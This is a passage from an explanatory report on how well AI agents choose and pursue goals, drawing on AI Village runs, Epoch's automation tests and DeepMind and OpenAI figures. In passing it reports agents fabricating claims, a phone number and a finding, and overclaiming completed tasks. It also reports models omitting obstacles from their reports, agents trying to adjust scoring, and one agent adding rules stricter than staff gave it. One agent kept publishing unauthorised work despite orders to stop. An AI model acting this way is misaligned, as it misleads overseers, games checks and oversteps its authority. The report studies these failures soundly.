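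Few of the false claims seem to have been deliberate. In 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning from 2025, AI Digest found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Other falsehoods appeared with no stated intention. For example, Claude agents tried to send roughly 300 emails to charities and others, and most of the emails contained made-up claims. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist.

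### Weeks without an assigned goal

AI Digest has several times given the agents a week to pursue whatever they like. The assignment stays roughly the same, so these weeks give some idea of how the agents' choices have changed.

| Week | Work the agents finished | Where much of the time went |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A newsletter of eight articles | Reports of imaginary faults, and a search for a spreadsheet that never existed |
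| October 2025 | Six pieces of computer-generated art, several timelines, a news digest | Passwords, text editors and code formatting |
| December 2025 | A live activity dashboard, an 11,000-word guide to managing memory | Catalogues of supposed faults, and two and a half days spent transferring one file |
| February 2026 | A searchable history of the Village with 487 events | Work that agents wrongly reported as published, and two days on an email tool that never worked |

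Part of this seemingly encouraging trend comes from staff intervention. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that in August staff told o3 that its missing spreadsheet had never existed, and o3 began a "reconstructed" version. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) prints the opening message from October, which asked the agents to avoid documents and spreadsheets and to stop tracking bugs. These instructions removed the agents' two worst habits before the week began.

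The December message had no such rule, and the habit returned. Two Gemini models drew up an "Atlas of Friction" with a name for each supposed fault. On the second day, staff pointed out that most of the faults were the agents' own mistakes. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) quotes one agent, which decided that continuing would be "a waste of time" and changed course. The agents could reprioritize quickly once someone had told them what was wrong, but they had trouble working it out themselves.

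By February 2026, the agents were much better at working together. About a dozen of them added entries on past events to a single file at the same time, reserving blocks of numbers in the chat to avoid overwriting one another's work. Nobody had designed this method for them, whereas Carlini had to divide up the Linux kernel for the compiler agents that same month. However, listing past events is easier to divide among agents than finding one bug. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) also reports that after the agents declared every date correct, one of them found 34 events with wrong dates.

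AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a second account of the same week, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 spotted a quotation it had invented and attributed to a real person, and removed it before publishing. In 2025, o3 habitually created placeholder data and later treated it as real. But the agents still favoured quantity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays in two days about the problems of groups of agents, including one that argued that a synthesis would be more useful than another essay.

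In February staff had asked for something "new and different", but the largest projects were about the Village's own past. This may have been a poor choice, or the subject may simply have interested the agents. In a free week the agents have no set objective to judge their choices against, so those choices are better evidence of their habits than of their judgment.

Comparisons on assigned goals give clearer evidence of improvement. In the chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. In the digital museum project at the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and 3.7 Sonnet made 8. As of the 2025 review, GPT-5.2 had not switched to working on spreadsheets as o3 did, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks that had led Gemini 2.5 Pro to give up. These gains are mainly in speed and persistence. The museum had 52 exhibits, but visitors to its public page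 could see only six, according to AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025*.

New problems appeared in the summer of 2026. In a late August post, the AI Village team reports that when the goal was to maximize a score, many agents spent time working out how to adjust the scoring, although they sometimes corrected themselves or one another. GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, had the goal of contacting other AI agents but filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone, which were stricter than the rules staff had given it.

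The autumn results mostly concern how old and new models work together. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* covers the agent of that name up to late November. From July, the agent's individual goal was to write a serial, which passed 3,000 instalments by mid-October. It then wrote more than 4,400 poems in a few weeks. During a period set aside for reflection, it wrote an essay in favour of quality over quantity.

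On 11 November, Gemini 2.5 Pro joined a project to take a census of the world's AI agents, in which it was supposed to publish changes only when authorized. It published work it had not been assigned and approved twelve items after checking three. GPT-6 Astra recognized the drift and ordered it to stop several times, but could not end it. Each time, Gemini promised to stop and then acted on a command meant for another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from early 2025, so this episode is weak evidence of what the newest models can plan.

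### How far the results generalize

AI Digest calls the Village's results existence proofs, meaning they show what can happen, not how often it does. With few exceptions, each model has only one agent, with one history. A bad habit seen in that single run could occur in as few as 5% of fresh runs without the observation being surprising by the usual one-in-twenty standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded errors early on, came to expect more of them, and interpreted later misclicks accordingly. A new copy with an empty memory might never have developed this habit.

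The tools affect the results too. Agents in the Village mostly use a computer as people do, by looking at the screen and clicking, which early 2025 models were particularly bad at. The Village's scaffold is general-purpose, and someone could build a better one for almost any single goal. To check it, AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months in a scaffold based on Claude Code and noticed no major difference. That is reassuring, but it is an impression from one pair of agents.

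Agents also interfere with one another, so a strong model may look worse in the Village than it would alone. AI Digest gave a few of the goals to a single agent and found it was typically about as effective as the whole group. The review gives no figures or list of goals, so this is only weak evidence against the expectation that teams plan better than individuals. The group's extra work and ideas may be roughly offset by false beliefs and the time spent coordinating. Or the goals may have limits that more agents can't overcome, such as the number of people willing to donate to an AI's campaign.

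Other agents can still help an agent choose a direction. In the 2025 games contest, agents announced in a shared chat which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without the chat, the agents stuck with whatever game they found first.

Researchers can now check these accounts against the transcripts, which AI Digest began sharing with them in June 2026. The *AI Village dataset* contains about 1.14 million computer actions and 165,000 memory entries. It comes with warnings that the scaffold has changed repeatedly, so a change in behaviour may come from a new prompt rather than a new model, and that language models wrote the daily summaries without seeing what happened on the agents' computers. The timeline, for example, lists Claude Opus 4 as having completed 50 benchmark tasks in the summer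 of 2025, but the staff found in a review that it had done only a fraction of the number it claimed. Several of the episodes above rest on such summaries, so their details are less certain than the general pattern.

The first outside analyses have focused on unusual agents. By late November, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page listed guest posts on Gemini 2.5 Pro's worsening behaviour and on persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.2, along with grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for further work. Counting how often each model changes direction after a poor result, and checking whether the change helps, would be more useful for judging how well agents set subgoals.

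### The case for open-world evaluations

The Village is an example of an "open-world evaluation", a term used in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026). In these evaluations, an agent gets one long, messy task, usually in a real setting. People may help it with obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the logs. Tekofsky, who works on the Village, co-wrote the paper.

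Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. A high score may not carry over to real work, as sceptics of METR's chart also object, but an agent can also fail a benchmark because of a CAPTCHA or a usage limit when it could do everything else. Open-world evaluations avoid some of these problems by giving up scale. The researchers accept that such evaluations are hard to reproduce, can't be used to rank models and make it hard to separate the agent's work from the help it received.

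In the first trial, part of the CRUX project, researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were because of Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold, and the other was because the agent had forgotten where to find its login details.

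According to the logs, the agent invented a phone number when Apple's form required one, although it had asked for help with the login details. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number rather than ask. Apple's reviewers approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

The agent also improved its own way of working, a useful subgoal that nobody had suggested. Building and submitting the app cost $25, but checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975, partly because the researchers had set frequent checks. Partway through the wait, the agent handed the checks to subagents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

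The trial is good evidence that an agent can get through a bureaucratic process by working out the steps as it goes. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent can choose a direction or decide when to stop, because the task has a clear end point, the app appearing in the store. The Village's goals test those skills better, but its results are harder to interpret.

### Simulated societies

Researchers can regain some control by running agents in a simulation, where they can start every run from the same point and change one condition at a time. In the TerraLingua simulation, which Kozobarich describes, agents could leave written artifacts for others. The knowledge in these artifacts lasted when later agents read and reworked them, and had little effect when later agents ignored them. The Village's unread guides suggest the same thing, but only in the simulation could researchers study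 it under controlled conditions.

In one of those conditions, the researchers encouraged the agents to be more creative. The agents made more artifacts in the short term, but they paid less attention to finding their way around and gathering resources, and their society became less stable. A prompt that asks for more output can therefore draw effort away from the subgoals that the agents' other activities depend on.

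*Emergence World* (2026) runs its agents continuously for weeks, compares models from several companies and publishes the prompts and logs, so other researchers can attempt the same run, at least until a company withdraws one of the models. By contrast, nobody can repeat the first AI fundraiser, because donors have now seen one. But a simulation can't show whether agents would find willing donors, since its designers decide how everyone other than the agents behaves and which actions succeed.

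These worlds can test whether a weakness comes from the agents or from their circumstances. *ASIWorld* (October 2026) placed 14 configurations of frontier models in a survival game for seven hours, all with the same general-purpose coding scaffold. Most could stay alive, make basic items and recover from errors. They had more trouble turning a plan into a long series of stages, cooperating without a fixed procedure, and remembering small details and final steps. The Village's agents had much the same trouble with their museum, where they made 52 exhibits but left 46 out of public view.

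## Evidence from ordinary work

Most people who use agents want help with parts of an ordinary job. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested agents on the jobs of its own staff, who know from experience what a good result looks like.

The researcher Anson Ho made the first attempt in February 2026, giving AI agents three tasks. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one was rebuilding the interactive web page for an economic model, and another was moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. Ho counted a task as complete only if the product was good enough to use in practice, and the agents failed all three. In the article task, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas transferred some of the text but had trouble with the footnotes. Ho estimated a 10% chance that an agent could do that whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance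 by mid-2028.

### Eleven tasks at Epoch

In October 2026 Epoch expanded the idea into its Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design, which includes planning projects. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

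Epoch graded the results by hand against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 65% means the output met 65% of those requirements, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The group ran a second round in November with newer models.

| Round | Model | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
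| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 82% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

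A model can have a high average score and still fail every task, because one serious fault is enough for an editor to send the work back. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. As Hong and colleagues point out, models may also be scoring on the easier requirements, so the last 18% could take much longer to reach than the first 82%.

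The absence of passes also depends on which tasks Epoch keeps. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make agents look unable to do the job, however much of it they have taken over. Average scores are therefore a better measure of progress, as long as the tasks and grading stay the same.

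Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but they scored 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra also did no better on that work than GPT-6 Astra had a month earlier. Chance could account for part of the 17-point gap, since there were only 11 tasks. But if the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. So the index probably doesn't measure something that matters in this kind of work.

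### The pilot experiment

One of the failures concerned a pilot experiment on other AI models. Researchers run a pilot, a small trial before the main experiment, largely to find problems with their setup. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, had to limit how much text each model could produce, and it set the limit too low. In 22% of the runs, the model under test returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

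Such a mistake can ruin the results. If 100 runs produce 60 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 22 missing ones, the model's accuracy with enough room to answer could be anywhere from 60% to 82%. A text limit also most affects models that reason at length before they answer, so it can make the better of two models look worse.

A careful researcher would have opened a few of the empty runs, noticed that they had hit the limit, raised it and run the pilot again. Nobody could have planned this repair, because the need for it appeared only with the results. An agent has to add small, easy subgoals like this for itself when it reprioritizes. Astra also seems to have misread the aim. It treated the pilot as the experiment itself, but a pilot in which a fifth of the runs fail still succeeds if it leads to a better experiment.

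In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed the software for its own misclicks. Astra, a far stronger model, also looked for the cause of a failure everywhere except in its own actions. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, Astra had no score to show that something was wrong. Nothing in Epoch's task marked 22% as an error, and such a figure could be mistaken for data.

Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. This is compatible with the evidence that agents decompose objectives well and choose directions badly, because suggesting several directions doesn't require choosing among them, and a plausible list of steps is not yet an experiment. An experimental plan has to specify how many runs to do, what to compare them with, and which result would change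 the researcher's mind. Mantell and Stewart likewise identify the main weakness as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

### Old ideas and first drafts

Hong reports that in the November research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

Reusing ideas is a weakness when an agent has to choose a direction. An agent asked to plan a research project can produce an orderly plan made up of well-known questions, but the organization learns little from the answers. Kanke's agents also tended to begin with the obvious experiment.

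An agent that relies on its first attempt has stopped too early. It may also have failed to reprioritize, because a first result is usually the best evidence about what to do next. One of the CRUX agents cut its exploration short in the same way. Epoch allowed one submission, but an agent could still write a draft, criticize it and start again before submitting.

To pick out the key findings, an agent has to interpret the aim, because a finding matters only in relation to what somebody wants to know. Fable 5.1 had trouble selecting what mattered in October, when Epoch gave it many examples of the house style and asked for a graphic. It put so much information into the chart that the point was hard to see, whereas Epoch's own designer produced a clean, simple chart. In a longer project, an agent that can't tell which result matters will also have trouble deciding what to investigate next.

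An agent's preference for its own work makes its other faults harder to fix, because an agent that still prefers its own version after seeing a better one has no reason to revise. A second agent acting as critic may share the preference if it runs on the same model, as Rajasekaran's evaluator at first seemed to.

These tests are realistic but small. A model that could meet the standard on a fifth of such tasks would still fail all 11 in a set about 9% of the time. The tasks come from one organization with strong views about style, and its staff were grading systems that might replace them. Epoch also didn't give the agents comments on their first drafts, which most new employees get from a colleague. Agents might do much better with a single round of comments, though the person commenting would then supply some of the judgment.

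A test of tax work produced a similar result. Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* describes a benchmark of 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which agents have to investigate a client's records and spot issues the client may have overlooked. A client who has forgotten about some foreign income won't ask about it, so the agent has to decide to look for it. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met at least 95% of the requirements in 10.8% of its attempts. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in publishing a difficult benchmark.

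### How Google DeepMind counts steering

Companies that build AI have much more evidence in the records of their own engineers' work. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the code.

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that AI was completing 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes as of September. But only 11.9% of merge requests, the bundles of changes that engineers submit to the shared code, counted as fully autonomous, which meant that a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. If both percentages refer to the same set of changes, AI completed about 79% of them with three or more rounds of instructions, and people did most of the work on the remaining 9%.

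Counting rounds is a crude way to measure how much an engineer directs the agent. An engineer who asks for a function, then a test for it, then a clearer name for one variable has used three rounds, so the change counts as steered. If another engineer sets out the whole design in one ten-step message, the change counts as autonomous, even though the agent has far less to decide.

A record of steering doesn't show whether the agent needed it. Engineers may step in because the agent is going wrong, but they may also do so out of habit, because company rules require it, or because typing a correction is quicker than waiting to see whether the agent will find the problem. If agents would have produced an acceptable result without help in half of the steered cases, the share that needed a person would be 44%, not 88%. DeepMind could estimate how often agents need help by leaving them alone on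 a random sample of changes and having engineers judge the results without knowing which changes had been steered.

The records can also make agents look more independent than they are. Engineers choose what to delegate, and they probably keep the vaguest problems for themselves. Before an agent gets a task, someone has usually decided that the feature is worth building and where in the program it belongs. Even the 11.9% is therefore little evidence that agents can decide what a project needs, because it comes from work on small pieces that people had already chosen.

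Decrypt also reported that DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. That may seem odd for a laboratory where AI writes nine-tenths of the code. Huxiu explains it partly by Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a part of the work that takes a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose writing code takes 30% of a project's time and agents do it ten times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1.37. Even if the code appeared instantly, the factor would be 1.43, because people would still need as long as before to decide what to build, wait for training runs and interpret the results. Agents that could make those decisions would speed up part of the remaining 70%.

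A month later, the company's emphasis had changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's leader, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. That definition is broad enough to include a change that a person steered through ten rounds, so the two statements can both be true, although they leave very different impressions. Google has reasons to sound more ambitious when discussing its products than when discussing risk.

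### What OpenAI reports about its own models

OpenAI reports that its agents complete, without human assistance, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI adds that "humans are still central to AI development".

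Success without help is a better measure than the amount of help people happened to give. The 46% figure is also compatible with OpenAI's much less impressive internal horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. If both figures describe similar work and the research tasks typically take three hours, a curve of the type METR uses passes through both points and gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes. Success rates in real work would then fall slowly as tasks get longer, and agents would be useful for long tasks well before they were reliable on short ones.

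But a research task that takes two to four hours is already a subgoal, because someone has divided up a larger question and judged this part worth pursuing. Checking a training run is even more bounded, because what to watch and the rough signs of trouble are known in advance. The figures are OpenAI's own, and they don't cover projects of a week or more, in which the agent would have to divide up the work itself.

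Udinmwen also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Nobody can closely follow that much work. As people run more agents at once, they will steer each one less because their attention is limited, even if the agents are no better at directing themselves.

In the system card for its GPT-6.2 models, the safety document that accompanies the release, OpenAI concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). High is one level below Critical. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not reach High. The classification is based on how much a model could contribute to AI research, and a model could contribute a great deal by doing well-defined parts of it quickly. It is therefore weak evidence that Astra could take a vague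 question and manage the project alone.

Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the earlier GPT-6 Astra less formally, as the automated research intern he had wanted. Interns can do difficult work, but they usually work on questions that someone else has chosen. Latent Space's own writers, who had early access to the model and used more than 20 billion tokens on every practical task they could think of, went further and called it a fully capable AI engineer. They picked the tasks themselves, so their verdict is hard to compare with Epoch's grades.

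The system card also states that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. This affects how to read all the records of steering, because managers decide whether to step in largely on the basis of such reports. For example, an agent might be unable to open the dataset it needs, substitute an older one and leave this out of its summary. If the manager then approves the work, the company's records will show a project that needed no steering.

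### What users say about GPT-6.2 Astra

Reports from users are anecdotes, but they can point to problems that tests have missed. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out "what did the user want me to do". Mowshowitz says that the model often expands a task beyond what the user asked for, and is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz saw was negative, though some people liked the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a milder criticism, acknowledging that the company has more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

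Nobody knows how common these failures are. Annoyed users are more likely to post than satisfied ones, and people who have just received a more capable model may give it bigger and vaguer assignments. Habits that worked with an earlier model may also fail with a new one for a few weeks. The strongest independent support for the complaint is Epoch's result, in which Astra's score on real work stayed at 65% while its benchmark scores kept up with those of the best models.

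However, the same post also reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% on the alignment part of its GDPx benchmark, four times the 9.3% of Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. An agent can be careful about what it is allowed to do, for example by asking before it sends a file, and still be wrong about what the person wants.

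Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, had a much better experience with Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he asked the model to create the most impressive thing he could share with readers at its launch. It had to fit in a blog post, grab people quickly and show a range of abilities. The model produced a video with a twist ending in one attempt, without feedback, and Mollick credits it with creativity and judgment at the level of a human expert. Its choice was apparently less predictable than those most of Anthropic's swarms made when given a similar instruction.

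This is one result, and Mollick, who had early access to the model, was its only judge. The prompt also gave a good deal of detail about the audience and the intended effect. Mollick calls the model "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in important areas. The request may also have been easier than it looks, because almost any good surprise would have pleased him, whereas the model that drew Epoch's chart had to match a style that people at Epoch knew well but had never fully written down. Much ordinary work is like the chart, in that the instructions are loose but the people who receive the result know quite precisely what they will reject.
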